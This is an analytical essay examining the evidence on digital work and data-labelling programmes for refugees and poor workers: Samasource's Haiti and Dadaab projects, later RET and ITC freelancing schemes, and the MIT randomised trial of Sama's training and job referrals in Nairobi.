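The earthquake that struck Haiti on 12 January 2010 led to another Samasource project. Within days, anyone in Haiti could send a free text message to 4636 to report an emergency or ask for help. Most people wrote in Haitian Creole, which few foreign rescuers could read. About 2,000 volunteers, most of them Haitians living abroad, translated the messages, sorted them by type and marked their locations on a map, usually in under five minutes. The project, Mission 4636, handled about 80,000 messages and sent 45,000 useful reports to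 responders, mainly the United States military.

Samasource provided paid workers to replace the volunteers. Janah told Heppler, in *New platform revolutionizes the way emergency response takes place*, that Samasource had accepted a partner organisation in Mirebalais about 20 minutes before the earthquake. She planned to send 20 small laptops and have 15 to 20 translators working before the end of the month. Starting took longer than planned because the organisers had to find space for computers on aid shipments, the first internet connection did not work, and trainers had to fly in. Beginning around the sixth week, the paid workers gradually took over.

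Samasource's rates were 30 cents for translating and categorising a message and 20 cents for finding its location. By one count, the workers in Mirebalais processed about a quarter of all the reports. At the combined rate of 50 cents, that work would have been worth about $5,600 if the count covered only the 45,000 useful reports, or $10,000 if it covered all 80,000 messages. It is unclear how much of this went to the workers and how much to the partner. The US State Department later funded the paid work, so the jobs then depended on government money.

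CrowdFlower's own figures suggest that the Haitian centre did a much smaller share of the work. Hester, Shaw and Biewald (2010), in *Scalable crisis relief*, traced the internet addresses of 12,980 "workers" and found only 232 in Haiti, or 1.8 per cent. Another 9,289 had no known location. The total of 22,269 is also the number of messages that the paper sorts into categories, so its table evidently counts answers rather than people. If most of the answers with no known location came from Mirebalais, the two estimates would roughly agree.

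Accuracy is difficult to judge because, in the rush, CrowdFlower usually showed each message to only one person. Hester and colleagues concluded that they could not measure agreement between workers. But some messages reached more than one worker, because people sometimes sent the same message repeatedly and CrowdFlower's software briefly reissued old ones to test how reliable the workers were. These produced 9,170 repeated answers for 1,971 messages. Workers agreed on the emergency category 94 per cent of the time, not counting two categories that had caused confusion.

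One of the two was a shared mistake of the kind that voting cannot correct. The instructions reserved a category for places where agencies were already distributing food, but many workers used it for people asking for food. The repeated answers came from volunteers as well as paid workers, so they do not show how accurate Samasource's team was on its own. In 2011, a workshop on machine translation also included the messages in a shared task (Lewis, 2011), where research teams try out their systems on the same material.

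The workers were Haitians living in Haiti, so they were not refugees, and it is unknown whether the earthquake had displaced them. Hester and colleagues call them "earthquake survivors", a term that could cover almost anyone in the region. Janah told Heppler that people were fleeing the capital for towns such as Mirebalais, and she wanted to hire Haitians who had lost their livelihoods. But Robert Munro, who coordinated the volunteers, told Heppler that Samasource had already been training about 100 people in Haiti. If local organisers had recruited these people before the earthquake, many were probably residents of Mirebalais who still had their homes. Evaluators of a related mapping project cancelled a planned trip to Haiti, so they never interviewed the paid workers.

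### Later accounts of data labelling in Dadaab

Ten years after the Dadaab project ended, readers could easily have thought that it was still running, because two articles described this kind of work in Dadaab in the present tense. Rest of World's *Refugees help power machine learning advances at Microsoft, Facebook, and Amazon* (2021), by Phil Jones of the think tank Autonomy, begins with a woman in Dadaab who spends her days labelling videos, transcribing audio or teaching algorithms to recognise cats for companies in Silicon Valley. Jacobin's interview with Jones, *Microworkers are "Disempowered to a Degree Previously Unseen in Capitalist History"* (2021), repeated the scene that November. Jones also wrote *Work Without the Worker* (2021), a critical book about microwork.

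The essay gives no name, date or source for the woman, but its wording is very close to the BBC's report of June 2011. Hegarty described a "vast and dusty site" with a small hut "filled with computers", and Jones has the woman cross a "vast, dusty site" to a hut "lined with computers". The BBC report is therefore probably his source, which would date the scene to between 2009 and 2011. Hegarty's opening is also in the present tense, though Hegarty later reports that the work had stopped.

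Some details of Jones's account fit the early project. Refugees transcribed material, and the tasks in the Give Work app included choosing keywords for images. Jones also says that Sama recruits refugees for Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The closest match from 2009 is CrowdFlower, whose software let clients send jobs to Mechanical Turk or to Samasource's refugees, but this is weak support for a claim about Sama in 2021.

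Jones acknowledged in an interview with the Brazilian site DigiLabour that there was "very little recent information" about which camps the companies worked in or what they paid, partly because they had stopped publishing reports on their impact. The lack of reports is a fair criticism of the companies, but it is also a reason to say when the Dadaab scene took place.

Online work existed in Dadaab by 2021 through other programmes. The Norwegian Refugee Council's *Meet the refugees joining the digital economy* describes a course for hundreds of future freelancers, and Karimi's *Refugees in remote camp in Kenya are hooking up with the Gig Economy* profiles a refugee who found clients through online platforms. So Jones was right that some residents did digital work for distant companies. His scene of a central hut serving Silicon Valley fits Samasource's project, which had trained only 90 people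 in camps of about 300,000.

### Paul Parach in 2009 and 2011

Much of the published evidence about individual refugees in the project concerns Paul Parach. In 2009, Janah told Boing Boing that Parach had found her on Facebook a few weeks after the training and now had "power and social capital". That October, *Give Work iPhone app is designed to provide Kenyan refugees with jobs* (Belic, 2009) shared a video about two workers, Paul (probably Parach) and Eric, whose lives the system had improved. But *Work superhighway* reports that in June 2011 Parach and his colleagues had no work.

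Parach's case shows that a refugee could do paid digital work from Dadaab despite the heat, dust and legal restrictions. It is a poor guide to the usual experience, because CARE and Janah had selected the trainees for their education and publicity then featured the most appealing stories. Wronging Rights had predicted in 2009 that the skills would keep their value even if the jobs disappeared. To test that, somebody would have had to follow the trainees after 2011 and compare them with similar refugees who had not been offered the programme. Samasource does not appear to have published even how many weeks the 90 trainees worked or how much they earned.

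## What refugees earned in later online-work programmes

Aid agencies brought online work back to Dadaab in 2012, a year after the BBC found that Samasource's trainees there had none. RET, a charity for young people in crises, ran a programme there until its funding ended. In 2018 the International Trade Centre (ITC), an agency that helps small businesses in poorer countries to trade, began training freelancers there with the Norwegian Refugee Council. Samasource was a partner in both programmes. The organisers published income figures, but these are rough, and nobody outside the programmes appears to have checked them. ITC's programme also trained Kenyans who lived near the camps, so some of the income went to people who were not refugees.

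### RET's digital work programme

RET started in September 2012 with money from the US State Department's refugee bureau. It built digital centres and paid for internet connections, while UNHCR donated desktop computers and generators. Three people shared each computer. RET also gave out modems so that young people with household duties could learn and work at home. Participants needed a secondary education and some computer training, which most young people in the camps did not have.

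Samasource had tried such a programme in Dadaab only a few years earlier, but RET maintains that nobody had, which suggests that Samasource's project left little behind. Samasource was now one of several companies that agreed to link RET's trainees to possible jobs. The others included Daproim, Digital Divide Data and Appen, an Australian company that distributes data work to people online. RET does not break down the work by partner, so it is unclear how much, if any, Samasource supplied.

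RET's *Internet Entrepreneurs in Dadaab Refugee Camps* (2015) describes training in electronic record-keeping, transcription and optical character recognition, in which software turns scanned pages into text. It profiles Salat Mohamed, who joined in November 2014 and within two months was checking his colleagues' work before it went to the client, much as quality leads did in Samasource's centres. After nine months he was supporting his family and had begun an online degree. By then the programme was almost three years old, but RET counted only "dozens" of young people who had benefited.

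According to RET's later account, 41 per cent of participants found online jobs. They earned an average of 10,900 Kenyan shillings a month, and some made up to 60,000. The same account gives a range of $200 to $1,000 a month, which conflicts with the shilling figures. At the exchange rates of those years, roughly 85 to 105 shillings to the dollar, the average was about $105 to $130, well below the bottom of the range. The highest shilling figure was worth about $570 to $710, well short of $1,000.

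The dollar range may cover only the people who worked in RET's business centre, which appears just before it in the account, or only their best months. The shilling figures are safer to use because RET reports them with its other results, such as the 86 per cent of income that went on family needs, but they cover only people who found work. If the other 59 per cent earned nothing online, the average across all participants was about 4,500 shillings a month, or around $50. RET does not say how many people took part or how long their jobs lasted.

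In 2015 RET called the work a "durable livelihoods solution". The programme later ran out of money and closed because donors no longer prioritised young people's livelihoods. Kenya's plans to close some camps and move refugees also disrupted RET's efforts to continue. Some participants had bought laptops, with RET paying half the price, and could in principle carry on alone. Anyone who still relied on RET for a desk, an internet connection or an introduction to a client would have found that much harder.

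### Samasource's training course in 2018

In 2018 Samasource's training arm, Samasource Digital Basics, taught a course to about 100 refugees and local Kenyans for ITC and the Norwegian Refugee Council, followed by some mentoring. ITC's accounts do not mention any contracts from Samasource's own clients, although Samasource had been running a delivery centre in Nairobi since 2015. In 2009 Samasource had tried to find work for the refugees it trained, but the 2018 graduates had to find their own on websites such as Upwork, where freelancers worldwide bid for jobs.

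ITC's *Connecting Somali refugees and Kenyans to global markets for freelance services* describes a three-week course in internet research and office software. Trainers also helped participants set up profiles on freelancing sites and taught them to recognise fake jobs. ITC's other accounts give the course's length as three months and five months, presumably because they include the mentoring. Participants received no allowance apart from some help with transport, and ITC took the high attendance as a sign of success. About one in five of the first 70 graduates were women, compared with nine of the 16 trainees in Samasource's 2009 pilot.

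Eventually 83 people graduated, and 70 of them formed the Dadaab Collective to sell their services together. ITC's *Leveraging technology and trade to create jobs for refugees and host communities* (2019) reports that by July 2019 half of the 70 had found work and had earned just over $3,000 in total. That is about $86 for each person who found work, or $36 for each graduate.

The same initiative trained 50 artisans in Dadaab, who sold just over $2,800 worth of baskets and scarves, or about $56 per artisan. Their profit was smaller because they had to pay for materials, but online work had still not proved clearly better than weaving baskets.

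### What the Dadaab Collective earned

The Collective became a registered agency with its own bank account. It bids for jobs as a group and shares them out among its members. It had 19 active members in 2019 and 117 about six years later, by which time it had earned $47,000, according to ITC's *Meet the refugees working as digital nomads*. That is only slightly more than the $43,200 that one worker on Kenya's average pay of about $600 a month would earn in six years. ITC nevertheless considers the Collective's total impressive, given that average.

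The total comes to about $7,800 a year. The amount per person depends on how many members shared it, and ITC gives the membership only for the beginning and the end. If the group grew steadily, it had 68 members on average.

| Members sharing the income | Per member per year | Per member per month |
|---|---|---|
| 19, as in 2019 | $412 | $34 |
| 68, the midpoint | $115 | $10 |
| 117, the latest figure | $67 | $6 |

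Hawo Abdi, a single mother of two, had earned 8,000 shillings (about $70) a month as a community worker in the camp before she joined the Collective. Even if the Collective's entire income had gone to its original 19 members, they would have averaged half that amount. The comparison is a little unfair to freelancing, because members could work for a few hours a week and keep another job. There were also few community-worker jobs available. RET's successful participants averaged 10,900 shillings, but the average for everyone in its programme was well under 8,000.

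Some members earned far more than these averages. Abdi's first interpreting job paid almost $250, about three and a half times her old monthly wage. The Norwegian Refugee Council reported in 2021 that Mohamed Omar, a translator, had averaged $700 a month since June 2020. Another member, Osman Abdullahi, made $500 in a good month.

These cases are hard to reconcile with the Collective's total. A year at Omar's rate would bring in $8,400, or 18 per cent of what ITC reports for the whole group over six years. The likely explanations are that a few people earned most of the money and that the best freelancers also had their own clients, who paid them outside the Collective.

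ITC's article also gives two figures for the number of completed projects, 1,350 and 350. One is probably a typing error, but nothing in the article shows which. The average project paid $35 if there were 1,350 projects and $134 if there were 350.

ITC's *Case study*, from its annual report for 2022, states that young refugees and local Kenyans earned more than $60,000 through a partnership with Amazon's Mechanical Turk. At least one member of the Collective took part, but the sum exceeds the Collective's income for all six years, so ITC must have counted it separately. Adding all of it to the $47,000 would raise the average to about $260 a year for 68 members, which is still less than four months of Abdi's pay as a community worker. The partnership may also be the basis for Phil Jones's claim that refugees were doing Mechanical Turk tasks, although ITC's account does not mention Sama.

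Some of the Collective's income came from the aid agencies that supported it. ITC hired members to translate an online course into Somali, and it lists itself, the Norwegian Refugee Council and the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for labour standards, among the partners behind the $47,000. The Collective also had commercial clients, including a Nairobi television channel that hired five freelancers. ITC does not publish how much came from each group, so the total is an uncertain guide to demand from ordinary customers.

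### Translation and data labelling

Most of the well-paid work in these accounts was translation or interpreting. The Collective also offers transcription, data entry, graphic design and web research, but ITC's list of the Collective's services does not include data annotation. Mohidin Muktar, the freelancer Karimi profiled in Dadaab, did some annotation, but the job he singled out was a translation. It paid 198,000 shillings for 20 days' work, about what a community worker on 8,000 shillings a month would earn in two years.

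A refugee who speaks Somali and English has a skill few other freelancers can offer. Almost anyone with basic English can draw boxes around cars, so refugees who label images compete with millions of people who have better computers and cheaper electricity. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR's *Emerging practices to improve access to and working conditions* (2024), a study of refugees on online work platforms, cites average earnings of $7.60 an hour on freelancing sites and $3.30 on sites for small tasks. Those averages cover all workers, most of whom are not refugees.

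One person told the study's researchers that medical interpreting work was easier to find than general interpreting work because few people had the qualification. The required course takes 40 hours and costs $300, which is more than a community worker in Dadaab earns in four months.

Annotators also had long periods without work. One agency told the researchers it could keep its annotators busy only 15 to 20 per cent of the time. It wanted to employ them but had too few orders, which also made it reluctant to pay for training. In a 160-hour month, that is 24 to 32 hours of paid work. At an illustrative $3 an hour, an annotator would earn $72 to $96, about the same as or slightly more than a community worker's wage, but would have to stay available for the rest of the month.

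### Refugees who label data elsewhere

The best-documented labelling programme for displaced people is Humans in the Loop, a social enterprise founded in Bulgaria in 2017. It wins image-labelling contracts from companies in Western Europe and the United States, then passes the tasks to people affected by conflict in several countries. Local charities recruit and manage the workers, and can pay them in cash if they have no bank account. New workers are paid to practise on mock projects.

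By 2024 Humans in the Loop had distributed more than 1.2 million euros to over 1,000 people, according to UNDP, ILO and UNHCR. That is an average of about 1,200 euros each over as much as seven years, so for most of them it was probably occasional income. The organisation follows national minimum wages and has a health insurance fund for anyone who has worked on a project in the past year. Payouts are capped at what the person earned in that year, so people with little work get the least protection.

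Humans in the Loop has also worked in Kenya, where 40 trainees from Kakuma refugee camp and the surrounding Turkana region learned annotation in a pilot run by the ILO. The three UN agencies call the pilot successful but do not report how many of the 40 were refugees or what they earned.

Other schemes have been less secure. LevelApp, a platform that found online work for refugees and other disadvantaged young people, suddenly lost major clients at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Towards decent work for young refugees and host communities* (2021), Andreas Hackl, a researcher at the University of Edinburgh, blames the platform's dependence on a few companies. He had already come across this kind of online work among refugees in Lebanon. His *Refugee work in the digital economy*, a collection of papers from a 2019 workshop, describes how refugees who cannot travel label satellite images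 and street scenes from distant countries to train driverless cars. Working remotely strengthened the wish to leave for some of the refugees he met.

Labour in the camps is cheap, but the records from Dadaab suggest that technology companies made little use of it. RET's trainees and the Collective's members were available for far more work than clients wanted done. In *The Refugee Camp as Labo(u)ratory*, by contrast, the scholar Ariana Dongus describes camps as reservoirs of cheap labour for the technology industry.

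### Connections, documents and payment

Hackl's 2021 report, written for the ILO, draws on 46 interviews in Kenya, Uganda and Egypt with refugees, other young people, training providers and platforms. Hackl found that the ITC scheme's freelancers in the camps had unreliable electricity and internet connections. Most jobs came from the United States, so they often had to work at night, when the supply was worst. Ali Hassan Abdi, a member of the Collective, spent part of the five dollars from his first job on mobile data because he could not use the Norwegian Refugee Council's free connection at night.

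Identity documents were another obstacle, because platforms check who their workers are and many do not recognise refugee papers. Upwork now accepts UNHCR documents, but Hackl's interviewees also complained that the government was slow to renew refugee identity cards. Some refugees share one account, which lets newcomers benefit from the reputation others have built. Forced Migration Review presents this as a useful solution if people do it ethically, but there is a risk that the person who controls the account will withhold the others' earnings.

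Refugees can have difficulty getting paid even after the client has approved their work. Banks and payment companies must identify their customers too, and many refugees cannot open an account. RET's participants received money through Skrill, an online payment service, and moved it to M-Pesa, the Kenyan mobile-money system. Elsewhere, refugees ask relatives abroad to collect their pay or use informal brokers, which exposes them to fraud. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR found that currency conversion fees can exceed the earnings.

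Kenya's permit rules made it harder for RET's trainees to get work from local companies. RET tried to get round the rules through its agreements with impact-sourcing firms. Governments rarely enforce their work rules on international platforms, so refugees can often earn money there without a permit. The same lack of regulation leaves them with little protection if a client refuses to pay. Almost all platforms also treat their workers as self-employed, so they get no sick pay or guaranteed hours.

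Freelancers must spend a lot of time looking for work before they earn anything. Staff of the ITC scheme told Hackl that it was hard to give refugees the "right mindset" for this. Hackl thinks the refugees had good reason to hesitate, since they might spend weeks bidding without getting a job. A parent who depends on food rations and has no savings may have to collect firewood or carry loads instead of taking that risk. The training asked refugees to accept the platforms' business model, in which workers look for customers in their own unpaid time.

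An organisation that finds the clients can remove much of this burden, but somebody has to pay for its work. Hackl found that such intermediaries took between 10 and 50 per cent of workers' earnings. Under an ILO convention, private employment agencies should not charge workers at all. The intermediaries replied that the commission kept them in business and paid for continuing support. That is a reasonable defence of some charge, especially where no donor covers the costs, but at 50 per cent workers pay as much for the service as they keep.

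### How the programmes compare with other online work

In their review of the field, *Refugees in the Digital Economy* (2022), Evan Easton-Calabria and Andreas Hackl concluded that online work was neither a sustainable form of humanitarian relief nor a source of decent work on a large scale. *Connecting Without Protecting* (2022), from the same journal issue, adds that aid organisations can introduce refugees to online clients but lack the power to change pay or conditions. The Dadaab figures support both judgments. Even 117 members are a tiny share of the 425,000 residents ITC counts there, and their average income would not support a family.

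But low earnings are normal on these platforms, and not only for refugees. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR calculate that Upwork's sales in 2019 were $101 per registered user, close to the Collective's likely average of $115 per member. They also cite an estimate that only 9.3 million of the 163 million profiles on online work platforms, or about 6 per cent, belonged to people who had ever found work there. By comparison, 41 per cent of RET's participants found online jobs, as did half of the Collective's first 70 members.

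This is the best evidence in the programmes' favour, although it makes them look somewhat better than they were. Many people open an Upwork profile out of curiosity and never return, whereas the refugees had chosen to take a course and had mentors to help them. That help probably mattered, since Hackl found that results were best where an intermediary did the most to find clients and support the workers.

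The organisers also point to benefits that monthly averages leave out. Several participants used their earnings for university courses or school fees. Former trainees in the Collective now teach newcomers, and RET's participants hoped to use their skills in Somalia if they returned. The programmes were much less useful to refugees with little schooling. Meredith Byrne writes in the 2019 workshop collection that the work usually requires English and digital skills, so it is not an opportunity for the most vulnerable people.

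### Donors and missing evidence

Donors paid for nearly everything that made the work possible. The Dutch foreign ministry funded the ITC scheme, and the European Union funded a related three-year project in Dadaab, which was ending when ITC wrote its report for 2022. The Dadaab Collective outlasted that project, but the ILO was still supporting its training in 2025. Cambridge Judge Business School's *A growing, untapped workforce* names the Collective and Humans in the Loop among groups doing valuable work, but finds that most such groups operate on a small scale with fragmented funding.

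Donor support also affects what the organisers publish. RET and ITC needed further grants, and RET's account ends by offering to repeat the programme when money becomes available. They had more reason to feature a translator earning $700 a month than to look for a trainee who gave up after six weeks. Independent reviews only partly correct this. UNDP, ILO and UNHCR asked organisations for examples of promising practice, received few replies from platforms and interviewed only nine platform workers.

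None of these studies compared trainees with similar refugees who had not taken a course. The people who enrolled were better educated than most of their neighbours, and some might have found paid work anyway. In *Digital Responsibility* (2023), Easton-Calabria called for more rigorous monitoring of training results. For Dadaab, even simple records would help, such as each graduate's months of work, hours and clients.

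The organisers have not published the cost per trainee either. Graduates of the 2018 course had earned an average of $36 by the following July, and a course with trainers from Nairobi, computers and months of mentoring must have cost many times that per person. If their earnings stayed that low, the refugees would have gained more from being given the money spent on the course.

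## The randomised trial of Sama's training and jobs in Nairobi

Between 2017 and 2020, Samasource and economists from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial in Nairobi. It compared trainees with similar people who had not taken part, which none of the programmes in Dadaab did. A lottery assigned 1,115 young applicants to training with a job referral, training alone, or neither. *Evaluating Sama's Training and Job Programs in Nairobi, Kenya* (Atkin, Schoar and Wahnschafft, 2021) reports that applicants who received training and a referral earned 37 per cent more after 2.5 years than those who received neither. Training without a referral brought no clear gain. The participants were poor city residents, and the paper does not report whether any were refugees.

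### The applicants and the lottery

Samasource found applicants for AI 101, a free course, through community organisations in Nairobi's low-income settlements. Applicants had to be between 18 and 35, hold a secondary school certificate and speak good English. Half were women, the average age was 24, and about 60 per cent had no work when the study began. The course ran for five hours a day over ten days and taught basic computer skills, the kinds of task that Samasource's clients ordered, and how to look for a job.

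The lottery put 281 applicants in a control group, which received nothing. Samasource told them that they could not apply again for one to two years. Another 286 could take the course and then look for work anywhere except Samasource's delivery centre. The remaining 548 could take the course, and Samasource also referred them for jobs at the centre. They still had to pass interviews and other checks, but they had good reason to expect a job.

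Samasource's trainers worked closely with these communities and found it hard to turn applicants away. Mehta and Shearer explain in *Measuring Impact Right* that the company therefore held a physical lottery during enrolment, so that people could see that only luck had kept them out. Interviewers phoned the participants about 16 months after the first survey and again after about 2.5 years.

Young people's earnings often rise without any help, so the trial needed a control group to separate Samasource's effect from improvements that would have happened anyway. The control group's average monthly earnings rose from 3,686 Kenyan shillings at the start to 13,440 by the final survey, and the share of its members without work fell from 61 to 30 per cent.

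### Comparing people by assignment

Only about half of the referral group ever worked at Samasource, and 37 per cent were working there when interviewers contacted them. The researchers still counted everyone in the group, including people who never got a job or never attended the course, an approach called intention-to-treat analysis. Those who got jobs had finished the course and passed several rounds of selection, so they were probably more capable or determined than the average applicant. Comparing only them with the whole control group would mix up the effect of the job with the effect of those qualities. The lottery made the two full groups similar, so a fair comparison has to include everyone in both.

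For each outcome, such as monthly earnings, the researchers estimated this equation:

yᵢₜ = β₁Trainingᵢ + β₂Referralᵢ + γyᵢ₀ + δᵢₑ + δᵢₛ + εᵢₜ

Here yᵢₜ is what person i earned at follow-up survey t. "Training" equals 1 for people in the training-only group and 0 for everyone else, while "Referral" equals 1 for people who got both training and a referral and 0 for everyone else. Both are 0 for the control group, so β₁ and β₂ measure the average difference in earnings between each of the other groups and the control group. γyᵢ₀ adjusts for what the person earned at the start, and the two δ terms adjust for the months in which the person enrolled and answered the survey. εᵢₜ covers everything else that affects earnings, including luck.

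The groups had almost identical earnings at the start, as they should after a lottery, but their working hours differed more. The control group worked 11.7 hours a week, about 5 more than the training-only group and 6 more than the referral group. A gap this large would very rarely arise by chance, even among the 16 characteristics the researchers checked, so enrolment or the timing of the first interviews may have differed between groups. The gap probably does not explain the later gains, because the researchers adjust for starting hours and the groups with offers from Samasource started out working less.

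### Earnings, unemployment and hours after 2.5 years

The table gives the control group's average in the final survey and how far the other two groups differed from it. "Not significant" means the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level, so chance could plausibly explain it.

| Outcome | Control group | Training only | Training and referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings, shillings | 13,440 | +2,033 (not significant) | +4,973 |
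| Without work | 30% | −1 point (not significant) | −10 points |
| Hours worked per week | 27.3 | +0.7 (not significant) | +6.0 |
| Women's monthly earnings | 10,214 | −100 (not significant) | +6,146 |
| Men's monthly earnings | 17,219 | +3,753 (not significant) | +4,398 (not significant) |

The figure of 37 per cent comes from the gain of 4,973 shillings, a little under $50. Judging by the paper's standard errors, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 59 per cent. The gain was 30 per cent at the first follow-up, so the advantage lasted for at least another year.

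Unemployment fell by 10 percentage points, from 30 to about 20 per cent, a reduction of a third. Sama's *RCT Results from MIT*, by the company's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, describes this as "10% lower", which understates the fall.

People in the referral group were also about twice as likely as the control group to have a salaried job. They rated their lives half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 10 and were 10 percentage points more likely to have a bank account. Their reported savings were 7,724 shillings higher, but only 342 people answered that question and the difference is not significant at the 5 per cent level.

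Some of the extra earnings replaced money from relatives and the government. The control group received an average of 1,596 shillings a month in these transfers, and the referral group received 1,045 shillings less. Adding the transfers to earnings reduces the gain from 37 to about 26 per cent. The rest of the benefit presumably went mostly to relatives, who could send less.

### How much of the gain came from extra hours

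The referral group earned 37 per cent more than the control group, partly because it worked 22 per cent more hours. Its pay per hour was roughly 12 per cent higher (1.37 divided by 1.22 is about 1.12). At the control group's hourly rate, the extra hours alone would have raised earnings by 22 per cent, which is about three-fifths of the gain.

Most of the extra hours came from people who would otherwise have had no work. The share with a job rose from about 70 to 80 per cent, while those in work did only about 6 per cent more hours each than workers in the control group. Extra hours benefit somebody who wants a job and cannot find one, but someone who moved from a shorter week in a shop to nine-hour shifts at a delivery centre might value them less.

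Each of these figures is one group average divided by another, so it does not show what any particular worker earned per hour. The figures also depend on how well people remembered their hours and income.

### Results for women and men

Women in the referral group earned 60 per cent more than women in the control group, while for men the difference was 26 per cent. The percentages differ partly because women in the control group earned so little. In shillings, women gained 6,146 and men gained 4,398, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Even with a referral, women earned slightly less on average than men in the control group.

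Women in the referral group earned about 31 per cent more per hour by the same rough division, and men about 5 per cent more. The referral also added little to what men gained from the course. Men with training alone gained 3,753 shillings, about 650 less than men who also had a referral. Women with training alone earned slightly less than the control group, worked two hours a week less and were 5 percentage points more likely to be out of work. None of those three differences is significant, but the gap between women with and without a referral is. The chance of a Samasource job therefore seems to have mattered mainly to women, who may have had more trouble finding comparable work elsewhere.

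Impact Investor's *One AI impact company's pursuit of proof* (2021) misreports the trial's result for women. It says that women employed by Sama earn 60 per cent more than the average. The trial's figure covers all the women Samasource referred, including those who never worked there, and compares them only with other women.

### What happened to people with training alone

Sixteen months after the first survey, the training-only group seemed to be worse off than people who had received nothing. Their average earnings were 596 shillings lower, which could easily be chance, but the difference was statistically significant when the researchers measured earnings on an inverse hyperbolic sine scale.

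The scale works much like a logarithm but can include people who earn nothing. Moving from zero to 10,000 shillings a month adds about 9.9 units, while doubling from 10,000 to 20,000 adds only 0.7. A fall therefore usually means that more people had no earnings. Consistent with this, unemployment was about 6 percentage points higher in the training-only group than in the control group, although the difference is not significant.

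Atkin and colleagues think the course made people hope for a technical job without giving them a way to get one. At the first follow-up, about 17 per cent of the training-only group worked in information technology, outsourcing or online freelancing, compared with 7 per cent of the control group. Far fewer worked in shops or transport. By the final survey, the difference in technology jobs had fallen from about 10 percentage points to 5 and was no longer statistically significant. Men in particular had apparently stopped waiting and taken other work.

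Samasource may have encouraged the training-only group to wait by telling them they could apply for its jobs after about a year. The study then ran longer than planned, and they remained ineligible. The researchers reasoned that if this promise had kept people waiting, those interviewed after more than a year should have given up and found other work. They saw no such recovery and concluded that the promise was not to blame. The test is weak because its estimates are imprecise and people may have kept waiting after the date passed, in which case the study itself caused some of the early loss.

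At the final survey, the training-only group was earning 15 per cent more than the control group, with a plausible range from about 10 per cent less to about 41 per cent more. J-PAL's *The Impact of Tech-Training and Job Referrals for Youth in Kenya*, a summary from a research centre at MIT, concludes that training alone "did not increase" earnings. That conclusion is too definite, because the trial was too small to rule out a useful gain.

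The prospect of a job made people more likely to turn up. Attendance was 10 percentage points higher in the referral group, and completion was 14 points higher. Quiz scores were about the same in both groups, though few people's scores were available.

### The effect of taking a job at Samasource

The average gain across everyone with a referral, 4,973 shillings a month, probably understates the gain for those who took a job at Samasource. As a rough estimate, if the half who never worked there gained nothing, the other half would have gained an average of about 9,900 shillings a month (4,973 divided by 0.5), or 74 per cent of the control group's average earnings.

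The researchers' appendix gives a figure only half as large, 4,932 shillings, and it is not significant. It is smaller because their method credits part of the gain to the course. The arithmetic is easy to reproduce approximately:

1. In the training-only group, average earnings rose by 2,033 shillings and course completion by 66 percentage points compared with the control group. Dividing 2,033 by 0.66 makes the course worth about 3,060 shillings to each person who completed it.
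2. In the referral group, completion was about 80 points higher than in the control group. The course therefore accounts for about 2,460 of that group's 4,973 shillings.
3. The remaining 2,510 shillings came from the half who took jobs, or about 5,000 shillings each.

A job added about 5,000 shillings a month if the training-only group's gain was real, and closer to 9,900 if that gain was due to chance. The appendix method also assumes that the course had the same effect on both groups, which is doubtful if people without a referral spent months holding out for jobs they could not get.

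According to the appendix, working at Samasource reduced a person's chance of being out of work by 19 percentage points and added 10.5 hours to their working week. Both results are statistically significant. The jobs therefore gave work to many people who would not have found it otherwise, but their effect on final earnings is much less certain.

### People whom the interviewers missed

At the first follow-up, interviewers reached about 91 per cent of the control group but only about 62 per cent of the referral group. People with jobs at Samasource were often at work when interviewers phoned. Because the missing people were more likely to have jobs, the first survey probably understates the benefit of a referral.

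Interviewers later largely solved the problem by calling outside working hours. In the final survey they reached 86 per cent of the referral group, 85 per cent of the control group and 79 per cent of the training-only group. The 30 per cent gain at 16 months is therefore less reliable than the 37 per cent gain at the end. The paper's table of response rates lists 1,218 people for the first follow-up and 1,204 for the second, more than the 1,115 reported to have enrolled, and does not explain the difference.

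### The pandemic and the hiring surge

About a fifth of the final interviews took place after Kenya introduced Covid-19 restrictions in March 2020. Samasource's staff could continue their work from home, unlike many other workers in Nairobi. Among people interviewed before the restrictions, the referral group earned 27 per cent more than the control group. They also worked about 13 per cent more hours, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

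Atkin and colleagues write that most of the main results do not change noticeably when they leave out the pandemic. But the fall from 37 to 27 per cent is large enough to matter, and the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary times. Chance could also easily explain the difference in earnings, in the earlier interviews, between people with a referral and people with training alone.

The researchers also see reasonably strong evidence that Samasource's jobs protected people's incomes in the pandemic. This is plausible, but neither the control group's fall in earnings nor the referral group's relative gain is statistically significant. The evidence on hours worked is stronger. The referral group's advantage grew by about 10 hours a week after the restrictions began.

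A surge in hiring also affected the trial. Samasource won a large client contract and, for three months, insisted that everyone who won a place on the course also get a referral, so the referral group is almost twice as large as either of the others. The surge does not make the comparison with the control group unfair, because the equation adjusts for the month in which people enrolled. But many participants looked for work at Samasource when jobs there were unusually easy to get.

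Mehta told Shearer that the company could not hire for new positions until it had secured the work. Referrals in a quiet month would probably have helped fewer people, and referrals shortly before the mass redundancies of 2026 might have helped no one. If a participant had not taken a job during the surge, Samasource would presumably have given it to somebody else. The trial therefore measures the effect of a job on the person who gets it, not how many jobs the company added to Nairobi's economy.

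### People who had left Samasource

By the final survey, about 13 per cent of the referral group had worked at Samasource and left. They were earning roughly 8,200 shillings a month (about 61 per cent) more than the control group. The researchers suggest that other employers valued experience at Samasource, and that former staff could be selective about their next job.

This comparison is not randomised and covers only about 60 or 70 people. The leavers had passed Samasource's selection, and some probably left because they had already found something better. Such people might have done well without ever labelling images. The leavers were also about as likely as the control group to be out of work, so their higher average may come from a minority who found good jobs.

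A fairer test would randomly offer people temporary jobs and see how they fared after the jobs ended. Godlonton (2018), in *Employment Exposure*, used such an experiment with young men in urban Malawi, where a lottery affected their chance of a short-term job. The work experience brought large returns, and some of the largest were among men who scored poorly on a reading and arithmetic test. This makes it more plausible that time at Samasource helped people later, but the men, jobs and labour market were different.

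The timing of the final survey adds to the difficulty, because it came at about the point when a typical recruit would be leaving. People usually waited three or four months after the course for their job to start, and entry-level staff stayed for 25 months on average. Interviewing all three groups again now that Samasource's successor has shed its Nairobi workforce would be a much better test of whether the benefit outlasted the job.

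### Samasource's part in the study and who paid for it

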